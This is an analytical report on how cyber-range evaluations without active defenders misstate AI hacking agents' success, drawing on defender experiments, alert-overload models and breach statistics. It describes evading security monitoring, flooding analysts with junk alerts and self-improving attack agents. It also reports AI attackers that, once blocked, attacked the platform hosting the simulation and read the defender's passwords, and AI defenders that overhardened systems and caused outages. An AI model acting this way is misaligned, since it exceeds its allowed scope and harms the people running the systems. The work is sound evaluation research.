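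Correcting for defenders with an average doesn't work when attackers can choose their targets. A reader who lowers an estimate from 60% to 48% because a fifth of organisations are well monitored will underestimate the danger from any attacker who can recognise those organisations and avoid them.

Recognising them may not take much skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on anyone else. A hacker could similarly launch a low-effort, easily detected attack on a thousand companies, lose access to the ones that respond, and carry on in the rest.

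Attackers can't always choose a poorly defended target. Someone who wants the secrets of one particular laboratory has to face whatever security team it has, and the weakest targets may have little worth stealing. Murray and colleagues estimate that AI raises the number of successful ransomware attacks on small companies a good deal and on large ones only modestly, which loosely fits this picture.

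### Flooding the security team

The value of r for a given team depends partly on how many attacks it faces, because people can handle only so many alerts in a day and each additional attack adds more.

Take a SOC that can handle 100 alerts a day and gets 150 false ones even when nobody is attacking. Each attack adds about 3. If M attacks are under way at once and the analysts pick alerts at random, then

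r = 100 / (150 + 3M).

With s = 0.6, n = 32 and a = 0.1 as before, the formula gives these results:

| Simultaneous attacks (M) | Chance that someone acts on an alert (r) | Success rate | Attacks that succeed | Successes if r had stayed at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 22% | 29% | 29 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 54% | 542 | 69 |

A thousandfold increase in attacks produces nearly eight thousand times as many successes, because each attack draws defenders' attention away from the others, even if the attackers don't coordinate. A thousand simultaneous attacks seems more plausible for a firm that monitors the networks of several hundred customers than for a single company.

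Even so, 54% is below the undefended rate of 60%, and overload can't push success above that rate. Overload is a bigger problem for tests that include defenders. If an evaluator puts a security team into a range, sends in one AI attacker at a time and measures a 7% success rate, that figure would badly understate how often attackers succeed when a thousand arrive at once. The earlier result from the undefended range would be close to right. A test with a defender therefore has to vary the number of attackers, or at least give the defender a realistic amount of other work.

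In the formula, one real attack accompanied by 3,000 junk alerts works as well as a thousand real attacks. The idea predates AI hacking. Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, warned that the channel between a detection system and its operator has a fixed capacity, so an attacker who fills it with bogus data can neutralise the detection. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) compares this with knocking a website offline by sending it too many requests, except that the exhausted resource is human attention. New alerts can also interrupt inspections. *RADAMS* (2021) models operators who drop a half-finished inspection when a new alert arrives, which sends the dropped alert back into the queue. If real analysts do that, r falls faster than it does in the formula.

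Flooding mostly failed, however, in a simulation described in *Two Can Play That Game* (2018). Shah, Sinha and colleagues worked with the US Army Research Laboratory and used data from a real security operations centre. The centre received about 1,919 alerts an hour and could inspect 1,920, so it normally had almost no slack, but extra analysts in reserve could carry out another 28,800 inspections over two weeks. The researchers trained an attacker that could see the whole backlog and choose when to send additional alerts. It couldn't overwhelm the centre as long as it had fewer additional alerts than the centre had additional inspections.

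They then found a trick that worked. The defender could call in its reserve only in blocks of 60 inspections, so an attacker who sent alerts in smaller batches could make the defender waste it. The backlog then grew without limit. After they retrained the defender's policy against this trick, they found no other harmful strategy.

The SOC in the table is already a third short of capacity before anybody attacks, and the worked example gives it no reserve to call on. Shah and colleagues show that a fairly modest reserve, used well, can hold off an attacker with a limited supply of alerts. The example also assumes that analysts pick alerts at random, and a competent team would do better. If a thousand attacks come from the same AI system and look alike, analysts who understand one may be able to block the rest together.

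### When the response does the damage

Real defenders stop attacks, but they also disrupt the systems they protect. A hospital that suspects an intruder may disconnect its patient records to contain him. Doctors then lose access to the records, whether or not the intruder would have reached them.

Let H be the harm from a successful attack and C the harm from the response. If failed attacks raise as many alerts as successful ones, then the defender adds to the expected harm whenever

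C > sH.

The response prevents harm only in the fraction s of cases where the attack would have worked, but it does damage C every time. With s = 0.6, the response would have to do more than 60% as much damage as the attack to do more harm than it prevents. That is rare if the response is to isolate one laptop and less rare if it is to shut down a factory. The smaller s is, the less damage it takes, and if the attack had no chance of succeeding, any damage is enough.

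Many login pages lock an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker who wants disruption can enter wrong passwords for every employee and keep them all from working without breaking into anything. A success rate that counts only break-ins would record this attack as a failure.

A defender's mistake can also help the attack. Suppose an administrator logs in to an infected computer to investigate, and the intruder copies her password and uses it to complete a run that had been stuck. The proof that s is an upper limit doesn't apply here, because it assumes that defenders only stop attacks.

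This is the only route by which leaving out the defender directly causes an understatement. A range without defenders can't show the hospital's outage or the stolen administrator password. How much this matters depends on how often defenders' responses go badly wrong. The formula doesn't give that frequency, and Murray and colleagues don't separately estimate the harm from such responses, which would naturally belong in their damage factor. Defenders would have to be very clumsy to cause more harm than they prevent by stopping attacks, but the effect could be large when the attackers' aim is disruption.

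### Agents with no reason to hide

An alert count from a range with no defenders can badly mislead evaluators. Suppose they find a = 0.1 there and calculate from the formula that a good SOC would limit the AI system to a 12% success rate. On a real network, the attacker tells the system to avoid detection, and a drops to 0.02. The formula then gives a 43% success rate against the same SOC.

A careful attacker works more slowly and has to give up some routes, so hiding would also lower s. With these numbers, however, hiding would remain worthwhile until s fell from 60% to 16%.

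The alert count greatly understates the danger, but the success rate does not. The 60% is still an upper limit, because hiding is unlikely to help an AI system do better on a network with no defenders. The error arises when someone corrects for the missing defender using the alerts set off by an agent that wasn't trying to hide.

There is a little evidence that avoiding detection is not the hardest part of an attack for AI models. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model by today's standards, 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It did best on operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, with a success rate of 40%, compared with about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggest that operational security tasks depend less on long sequences of error-free commands. They also criticize evaluations for often overlooking evasion and detection avoidance. The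 challenges were separate exercises, so the results don't show that the model could have stayed hidden through a whole intrusion.

### Room to improve the agent

The value of s isn't fixed either, because attackers can improve the agent they start with. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested this with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, using no stronger model and no outside knowledge. They limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The agent started with a success rate of 58% on capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high-school students, and they improved its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline.

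The paper tested five ways to improve the agent. The agent could make more attempts at the same puzzle, take more turns within an attempt, or rewrite its own instructions after a failure. The other two methods were used before the attack. The model could be retrained on its own successful runs, or it could redesign the program that steers it. Rewriting the instructions gave the most improvement for the money. Retraining on only 33 successful runs improved results on new puzzles.

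Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because the agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded. Any test that runs an agent once, with plain instructions, will therefore understate s, whether or not the test includes a defender.

But the biggest gains came from methods that need many tries at the same target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can retry freely from those where a failed attempt makes the next one harder. An attacker can copy an encrypted file and attack the copy as often as he likes, but a login page can lock the account, or a security team can block his address. For targets of the second kind, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt. This leaves mainly the improvements that the attacker can make beforehand, on a copy or on similar systems, which tend to take more computing power.

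Leaving out the defender inflates the result more when evaluators give an AI system many attempts and count the best one than when they give it a single attempt. On a static target with s = 0.6, three independent tries give a 94% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network with r = 0.5, if the first alert that anyone acts on ends the whole campaign, the attacker can try again only after failures that nobody noticed. Even unlimited tries then give at most about a 13% chance of success, assuming failed tries are as long and as noisy as successful ones.

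The findings of Wei and colleagues support both sides of the dispute, because attackers can make an agent better than the one tested, but a defender takes away the easiest ways of doing so. The study used a weak model on easy puzzles, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to systems that already win every run on Zero Energy.

### Discounting too far

Finally, readers can understate the danger even if the evaluator makes no mistake. They might learn that a test had no defenders, recall that a good security team would reduce 60% to 12%, and apply the 12% to everyone. The right number for the invented population is 48%, so 12% is too low by a factor of four, while the uncorrected 60% was only a quarter too high.

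The papers discussed here don't address whether officials and executives really do this. But it is an easy mistake to make, because "a capable security team would have caught it" is often true and is easily taken to mean "somebody would have caught it". The second claim requires r in the formula to be large at nearly every organisation an attacker might choose, and no test range can show how many organisations meet that condition.

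## Experiments that add a defender

An experimenter can measure a defender's effect on an AI attacker by running the same attack on the same network with and without the defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, reports several such pairs of runs. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes AI security tools, produced the work with CYBER RANGES, which supplies training networks to armies, governments and companies. Every attacker in these runs used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders were also AI agents, running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics built for customers who can't send their data to an outside cloud.

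The paper's headline figures, 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them, are the share of flags or computers that an attacker captured, not the share of attacks that worked. Several results with defenders in the paper's tables are well above 55%.

### Guarding one computer or all of them

The simpler experiments used MHBench, an open-source set of simulated networks with flags placed on their computers. The attacker had 60 minutes. Without a defender, it captured all 6 flags on a network of six computers and 20 of 30 on a network of thirty.

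The researchers then tried different ways of placing defenders. They put one defender on a single computer that the attacker might have to pass through, gave every computer its own, or gave one central defender administrator access to the whole network.

Guarding a single computer made little difference. On the small network, the attacker entered through an unguarded web server and still took 4 of 6 flags. On the large network, it took between 18 and 21 of 30, depending on which computer was guarded and which model guarded it. The low of 18 was partly an accident, because the defender had blocked all traffic to its web server, including its own. That put the server and one computer behind it out of the attacker's reach.

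When the defenders covered every computer, the attacker took nothing on either network, whichever model was defending. One central defender did as well as thirty separate ones and cost between $1.31 and $6.41 a session.

These zeros come mainly from locking the network, not from catching an intruder. On the larger network, the defenders set every computer to refuse incoming traffic before the attacker had a lasting foothold, which made every server unreachable to customers as well as attackers. Only flags counted toward the score, so the defenders were not penalized for the outage. For a company willing to go offline, the undefended test overstated the attacker's haul by 67 to 100 percentage points. The overstatement is unknown, and presumably smaller, for a company that has to stay online.

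The choice of networks also left room for a large effect. A defender can't push a score below zero, so the overstatement can't exceed the undefended score. The researchers picked these two networks partly because the attacker did well on them. Across all eight MHBench networks, the attacker captured 41% of the flags.

The paper argues that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, because the defenders improve along with the attackers. That may be true in the long run, but here a small defending model was enough to hold a strong attacker at zero. When every attacker scores zero on a range, evaluators can't tell good attackers from bad ones, just as they can't when every attacker scores 100%.

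### What the attacker would have taken anyway

The researchers also used two larger networks from CYBER RANGES. One simulates a technology company with about 20 computers. The other, a military exercise, simulates a health provider and a government agency with about 15 computers between them. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network, administrator passwords for every computer and access to the monitoring software. The researchers ran each defender model once on each network, for four defended runs.

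On the company network, the attacker's best undefended session took 11 of the 13 computers it discovered, in 4 hours and 11 minutes. Against the Opus 4.6 defender, it took 6 in a little over 12 hours. The paper presents this as a 45% reduction in computers lost and a threefold delay. The reduction is unreliable because another undefended session on this network also ended with 6 of 13, after some of the workstations crashed. The delay is unreliable because the attacker in the defended session had already completed the decisive step, copying the password data for every account, by hour 4.5.

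The attacker won that run because the defender changed the account passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, where the attacker found one of the new account passwords. The alias2-mini defender changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours. The attacker again took 11 of 13.

On the military network, the attacker took over 16 computers when there was no defender and none when there was one. (The 16 include machines beyond the 15 that the researchers had counted.) But the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the 16, while one defended run lasted less than 7 hours and the other less than 5. A fairer comparison is between the defended runs and an undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, in which the attacker took over 3 computers, all of them firewalls.

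Even that may give the defender too much credit. The Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later, as a good security operations centre should. The alias2-mini defender, on the same network, put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched a part of the network where nothing was happening, and never noticed the attack. The attacker still got nothing, because the passwords were strong and the mail servers limited login attempts. This second run is close to an accidental control group, and it suggests that the attacker might have failed in the first run even if the Opus 4.6 defender had done nothing.

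The table shows the overstatement in these results, calculated as the share of targets taken without a defender minus the share taken with one, in percentage points. For the military network, the share without a defender comes from the undefended session of similar length.

| Network | Defender | Taken without a defender | Taken with a defender | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 computers | One computer guarded | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 33 |
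| MHBench, 6 computers | All guarded | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 100 |
| MHBench, 30 computers | One computer guarded | 20 of 30 | 18–21 of 30 | −3 to 7 |
| MHBench, 30 computers | All guarded | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 67 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 and 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 0 to 38 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6 and 11 of 13 | 11 of 13 | −38 to 0 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 20 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 20 |

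As expected, the defenders mostly lowered the attacker's score, and the negative numbers are probably noise. The reduction ranges from none to the attacker's entire score, depending on who is defending and how much of the network they cover. On the company network, the attacker gained control of the company's accounts with and without a defender, so by that measure leaving the defender out did not overstate the danger.

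The researchers don't state how many times they repeated the MHBench runs. They concede that defenders behave differently from run to run, and that judging them properly requires statistics over many runs.

### Twenty attacks on two networks

Two months later, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps heavily with the earlier one, reported twenty more attacks on the same company and military networks. The study mainly tested whether an AI attacker could imitate known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators, so Opus 4.6 attacked in the style of five groups, including Russian military intelligence's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitation faced each of the two defender models once on each network, for about six hours including the defender's 30-minute head start. Both networks had monitoring software.

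Balassone and colleagues count all ten attacks on the company network as compromises and all ten on the military network as defended or drawn, but the difference is slightly less clear-cut. They define a compromise as control of the network's accounts or at least three computers, yet one attacker on the company network took only two firewalls. One attacker on the military network also took two computers, after the defender's session had ended, and they count that run as a defence.

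There were no undefended runs this time, but the two undefended sessions from April can serve as a baseline for the company network. Attackers in those sessions took 8.5 computers on average. The five attackers this time averaged 4.6 against the Opus 4.6 defender and 9.8 against alias2-mini. By this comparison, a test without a defender overstates the losses by a factor of a little under two when the defender is Opus 4.6, and doesn't overstate them when it is alias2-mini. The comparison is rough because two sessions are a poor baseline and the later attackers had newer software and different instructions. Also, one attacker took all twelve computers, including the defender's own machine, which an undefended network wouldn't have had.

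The defenders noticed the attacker in thirteen runs, after between 8 minutes and about two hours. The median was 35 minutes on the company network and about 20 minutes on the military one. The defender never noticed the attacker in four runs according to the paper's table, or three according to its text. The remaining three runs have no detection time, for reasons such as a crash of the simulation's console.

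Detecting the attacker did not help the defenders much. In the run with the fastest detection, at 8 minutes, the attacker still went on to take all twelve computers. On the company network, the defenders detected seven of the ten attacks but lost computers in all seven. The detection rate alone would therefore make the company look fairly well defended.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the split to how the networks were built. On the company network, an attacker with one foothold could reach most of the rest, and the security tools still had their factory passwords. On the military network, internal barriers kept attackers at the edge, in one case despite more than 80,000 password guesses. They conclude that separating the parts of a network protected it better than real-time detection did, and that the most useful thing any defender did was changing the factory passwords before the attack.

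That is plausible, but the networks differed in several ways at once, including the strength of their passwords and how hard they had been to break into without a defender. The twenty runs covered only two networks, too few to show what kind of network holds out. Ten successful defences also leave room for doubt about the military network itself, because an attacker with a one-in-four chance of breaking in on each run would fail all ten about one time in eighteen.

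If Balassone and colleagues are right, we learn more from these experiments about hardened networks than about monitored ones. Changing passwords, closing off traffic and separating departments all work without anyone monitoring the network. In the clearest case of a defender catching and removing an intruder, the Opus 4.6 run on the military network in April, the attacker may already have been stuck. An evaluator could reproduce much of the measured effect by hardening the range and leaving out the defender, which is roughly what AISI did with Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra still broke into Zero Energy, with some help from a configuration error, so barriers that stopped Opus 4.6 in the spring may not stop newer models.

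### How the set-up favoured each side

The defenders in both papers had an easier job than most real ones. They had a head start, a complete description of the network and nothing else to do. An analyst in a security operations centre doesn't know when an attack will come, and spends much of the shift on false alarms. A defender whose only task is to stop an attack will also take drastic steps, such as cutting off a server, that an employee would have to justify to the rest of the company.

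The attackers in the April paper were instructed to be stealthy, yet one made 6,192 password guesses against the company network, and another set off 4,157 alerts on the military network within 32 minutes. The researchers say this probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they are. It also complicates the argument that AI agents trigger alerts only because test ranges give them no reason to hide, since these agents had both a reason and instructions to hide and still triggered many alerts. Whether a better prompt or a newer model would change that is an open question.

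The lack of ordinary staff to fool in the simulated networks worked against the attackers too. In one of the April runs, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails and nobody was there to open them. Unlike real criminals, the attackers also had orders to leave the defender's machine alone, because some had started attacking the platform that hosted the simulation when they were blocked.

All of this lowers the attacker's score, so the measured drop is probably larger than a typical company's security team would achieve. But AI defenders also made mistakes, some of them rather basic, that lowered their own performance. One on the company network in June caused five incidents by itself by hardening systems too aggressively. Another ran a script to protect the workstations, but the script left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. In this exceptional case the defender helped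 the attack, although nobody knows whether the attacker would have succeeded without the password. Human teams make mistakes too, and we can't tell from these experiments whether they make more or fewer.

Adding a defender also made a fair test harder to build, because the researchers had to keep the two sides separate. In one early run, the attacker and defender shared a host machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords. The researchers then gave each side its own machine.

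The companies also sell what they tested. *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release that Alias Robotics issued about two days after the April paper, promoted AI defenders to governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Its key findings include a fall in attackers' success from 100% to 0% but omit the company network that the attacker took over in both defended runs. *Synthetic APTs* declares no competing interests, although most of its authors work for the maker of alias2-mini and one works for the supplier of the ranges. To their credit, the papers report their defenders' failures in detail. I trust their run-by-run tables more than their abstracts.

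### Automatic defences and decoys

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. The defences are mostly part of the networks. Some networks have antivirus software, some have honeypots (fake services meant to attract intruders), and some have an AI agent that plays a defender and reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that start from a network's entry point. The others completed between 5.7% and 15.0%.

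When antivirus software removed a file that an agent had planted, the agent could often regain access quickly, so automated protection alone may not lower an AI attacker's success very much. But the agents also repeatedly set off honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs, so an analyst who read the logs would have had plenty of evidence of an attack.

The main results don't compare the same network with its defences on and off, so they don't show how much higher than 31.7% the undefended score would have been. The low scores also don't prove that the defences worked. Liu and colleagues trace typical failures to agents that wasted effort on computers with no weakness, or that took over a system and then didn't search it properly for passwords. Those agents would have failed on an undefended network too.

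Decoys, such as files of fake login details, raise an alert when an attacker opens them. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a study by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers.

If an attack met one decoy, and falling for it always ended the attack, a 60% success rate on a range without decoys would drop to about 13% for an AI model and 38% for a human. Leaving out the decoy would therefore overstate the AI attacker's success nearly fivefold and the human's by a factor of 1.6. In practice someone has to react to the decoy's alert, so this is the largest effect one decoy could have at those rates. The estimate also relies on figures from a vendor, Horizon3, whose chief executive was telling journalists that well-placed decoys could make AI attackers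 "completely obsolete", though he added that a capable attacker might recognise them.

### Evasion scores and the word "hardened"

Even if today's models are noisy, tests without defenders would miss part of the growth in danger if newer models are getting quieter. Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, carried out with OpenAI, provides some evidence on this. On small tasks that test evasion, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. Scores rose more between the two models on the other small tasks, from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On complete attack workflows, they rose from 27% to 59%.

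The evasion result rests on very few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 small tasks across the three subjects at least once. It never failed in the other two subjects, so the two tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. A moderate improvement could easily go undetected in such a small sample. Still, the contrast with the workflows, where the success rate doubled, is hard to dismiss altogether.

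If evasion really was flat, undefended tests exaggerate the absolute increase in success but not the proportional one. A team that stops four in five attacks by either model would cut their success rates from 27% and 59% to about 5% and 12%. The gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to about 6, but the newer model would still be 2.2 times as successful. Flat evasion scores are evidence against the claim that undefended tests understate the trend because models are becoming stealthier. They don't settle whether models are becoming fast enough to finish before anyone reacts, which evasion tasks aren't designed to measure.

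Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's finding that the same model broke into its hardened network in every run the model completed, because Irregular doesn't define the phrase and its hardest suite consists of attacks on individual pieces of software and hardware. In one example, GPT-6 Astra found a way to run its own code in a common web browser, but with the sandbox switched off. The sandbox keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and under normal settings the model would have needed another flaw to get past it.

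So "fully hardened" may mean a current product with all of its protections on. Zero Energy was a whole network, with old patches and some Windows protections off. On that reading, both results can be true, because a model that fails against the best-protected product can still take over a network by another route. Neither result involves a security team, so Irregular's sentence isn't evidence that defenders would stop GPT-6 Astra.

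### Human responders

The defenders in all the experiments with active defenders were AI agents. No known 2026 experiment measures how a team of human defenders changes a language-model attacker's success rate.

The closest experiment is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tests software trained to respond to intrusions. For comparison, five people with experience of reading logs did the same job on a network with simulated users going about their work. The attacker was an automated system called Lore. Three people faced its Guided version and two faced its Exploratory version. The simulated users make the network more like a security team's surroundings than a range without users would be. But the purpose was to compare defenders with each other, and five people split between two kinds of attack are too few to show what people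 in general would do.

AISI is well placed to run the missing experiment. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI planned ranges with real-time incident response, but no AISI results from such a range have turned up so far. In July, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders. Mathur's list of changes for the next version of Zero Energy doesn't include responders either.

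## How well real organisations are defended

Adding a security team to a test range makes the test more realistic only for organisations that have such a team. In the formula for success on a monitored network, r is the chance that someone acts on an alert in time. The values used for r so far were invented. Surveys and breach investigations rarely measure r directly, but they help narrow the range of plausible values.

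### Who has any monitoring

The best official figures on coverage come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran with the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, nearly all by telephone, and weighted the answers to represent the whole country. The survey leaves out sole traders and most public bodies, so its results don't show how well public hospitals or local councils are defended.

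| | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some logging or monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% | 19% |
| Outside cyber security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% | 25% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |

DSIT's definition of monitoring is generous. A business counts if it uses any tool designed for security monitoring, which 32% do, or if it does any monitoring of what its users are up to, which about a third do. A firm that bought an alarm system and never looked at it would qualify. So 48% is probably an upper limit on the share of businesses where someone can read an alert and act on it. (It could be a little low if some respondents forgot what an outside provider does for them.)

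A written incident response plan is a somewhat better sign that someone would act, although it only helps if people use it. At most 25% of all businesses have both monitoring and a plan. Among large businesses, at least 67% must have both, because 91% have one and 76% have the other, and those shares add up to 167%.

In the invented population used earlier, half of all organisations had nobody watching, which is close to DSIT's figure of 52% for UK businesses. But DSIT didn't ask how good the monitoring is at the other 48%. The formula shows how much that matters if we apply it again to The Last Ones, where the success rate was 60% with no defender. We can assume first that every business with monitoring has a good team (r = 0.5), and then that every one has an overloaded team (r = 0.05).

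| Businesses | Share without monitoring | Attacker's success if all the others have good teams | Attacker's success if all the others have overloaded teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 37% | 56% |
| Medium | 20% | 21% | 53% |
| Large | 9% | 16% | 52% |

For businesses as a whole, a test without defenders overstates the danger by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. For large businesses, the factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.8. We therefore learn little about a large company's risk from knowing that it has monitoring, because the risk depends on whether the monitoring works.

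The figures for all businesses are also the wrong ones for most purposes, because they count a bakery with five employees the same as a bank, and most businesses are more like the bakery. A bakery's network is nothing like The Last Ones, let alone Zero Energy. The ranges simulate companies like those in the medium and large rows, and most of those companies have at least bought the tools. The large row comes from only 155 companies, so sampling error alone could move the 91% by about five points either way.

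The tools need someone to look after them. In micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, the person most responsible for cyber security was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% had somebody in a specifically IT role. Many smaller firms pay an outside provider instead. Interviewees with small teams said one big advantage of these providers is that they can monitor and react outside working hours. That should raise r at night, when a small in-house team has gone home. But a provider's analysts may face attacks on many customers at once, the situation in which the overload calculation gave the worst results.

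DSIT's figures on breaches are weak evidence about r. Of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, only 19% reported a bad outcome such as lost files or stolen money, which DSIT takes as a sign that a large proportion of attacks fail. But about half of these businesses had experienced only phishing. An employee can stop a phishing attack by deleting the email, without any SOC, and this doesn't show how the company would handle an intruder who is already inside.

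DSIT also warns that its survey covers only the breaches and attacks that organisations noticed. Among large businesses, 69% reported one, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Large businesses may be attacked more often, or they may just notice more of the attacks.

Coverage may also be growing more uneven. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while organisations with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. techUK is a trade association whose members sell such defences, and it calls the gap a market opportunity. In the invented population, if the well-monitored fifth improved from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 and nobody else changed, the attacker's success rate against that fifth would drop from 12% to 3%, but the average across all organisations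 would only drop from 48% to 46%.

### How intruders get in

The NCSC's annual review for 2026, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, was published on 3 November and covers the twelve months to the end of August. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four ways: intruders exploited a flaw in an application that anyone on the internet can reach, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account, or exploited a remote service, such as the systems that let staff log in from home.

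This is mostly evidence about hardening. Patching promptly and configuring systems carefully would close many of these routes whether or not anyone was monitoring the network. The routes also matter for monitoring, mainly because they affect a, the chance that a step raises an alert. An intruder who logs in with an employee's real password looks a lot like the employee, and even a SOC that deals with every alert it gets (r = 1) would miss the intruder if nothing they did raised one.

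The 88% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't measure how many large organisations have these weaknesses. It also leaves out attacks that security teams stopped too early for anyone to consider them incidents. Over the same period, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. Many victims don't report attacks at all, and in DSIT's survey only 40% of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack told anyone outside the business about the most disruptive one.

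Still, the cases the NCSC did handle fit the claim that Zero Energy was better secured than many live networks. techUK reports that most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, and that even intruders linked to foreign states often used flaws that already had a patch. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said at the launch that far too many organisations rest on "weak technology and operational foundations", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

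The Zero Energy range was at least ten weeks behind on updates when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it, which may also be less unusual than it sounds. According to DSIT, two thirds of UK businesses have no policy of installing updates within 14 days, as do about a quarter of even the large ones, and businesses that have a policy don't necessarily follow it.

All of this concerns how networks are configured, so it bears on s, the success rate without a defender, and not on r.

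Patching also has limits, because even a company that installs every update within an hour is exposed if attackers exploit a flaw before its patch comes out. The company then depends on its monitoring. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers began exploiting new flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers knew about for months could heavily skew that average, so it doesn't mean that patches usually arrive too late.

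### Fourteen days and fifteen hours

Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud, investigates break-ins for paying customers. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks it investigated during 2025. The median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for spies and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired by foreign companies. Mandiant has a commercial interest in these figures because they make the services it sells more attractive.

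Fourteen days is 336 hours, long enough to do GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy almost 22 times over. If an organisation were equally likely to discover an intruder in any hour he was there, then

chance of discovery within t hours = 1 − 0.5^(t/336),

which comes to about 3% for a run of 15.4 hours and 1% for the fastest run, of a little over five hours. GPT-6 Astra's slower median run, at 42.6 hours, would face a chance of about 8%. In the earlier formula, with 32 steps and one alert for every ten steps, a 3% chance of stopping the attack corresponds to r ≈ 1%. That would make the typical SOC nearly useless, and the undefended range a nearly perfect model of the typical company.

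The 1% figure is almost certainly too low, because Mandiant only sees organisations that called in investigators, and an organisation that removes an intruder after twenty minutes seldom needs to. Suppose organisations catch 60 of every 100 intruders in the first hour and never call investigators about them, and the other 40 cases look like Mandiant's. Mandiant would still report a median of 14 days, but the chance of catching a 15-hour attack would be 61%, which corresponds to r ≈ 29%. The field data are compatible with 1%, 29% and other values of r.

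The data are also biased in the other direction. Nobody calls an investigator about an intruder who is never discovered, so the longest dwell times are missing.

The attackers differ as well. Mandiant's spies stayed hidden for months because they were trying to. An AI agent that moves through a network in an afternoon may set off far more alerts per hour than a patient human. On the test ranges in June, AI defenders that noticed the attack took a median of 20 to 35 minutes to do so, though they had nothing else to do and knew the network in advance. Real analysts probably take between half an hour and two weeks, a range too wide to be very useful, and their time depends a good deal on how much noise the attacker makes.

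In extortion cases, the dwell time may reflect when the attackers chose to announce themselves rather than how quickly the defenders could find them. Across all of Mandiant's cases, 52% of organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34% learned of it from a third party, and 14% learned of it from the attackers. In ransomware cases, 44% learned of it from the attackers. By then the attackers usually have what they need to demand money, so nobody acted in time on any alerts they had set off.

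Even among organisations that went on to hire expert investigators, nearly half learned about the intruder from somebody else. That share was higher in 2024, when only 43% found the intrusion themselves. The median dwell time still got longer, which Mandiant attributes mainly to a larger number of long espionage and North Korean cases. The longer median is therefore weak evidence that security teams are getting slower.

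The NCSC is one of the outsiders that warn organisations about possible compromises. Its Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations during the year that they might be compromised, ITPro reports, about 25 times the number of incidents in which the NCSC gave support. Some of those organisations presumably knew already, and some of the suspicions must have been wrong. As with any other alert, somebody at the organisation still has to read the warning and act on it.

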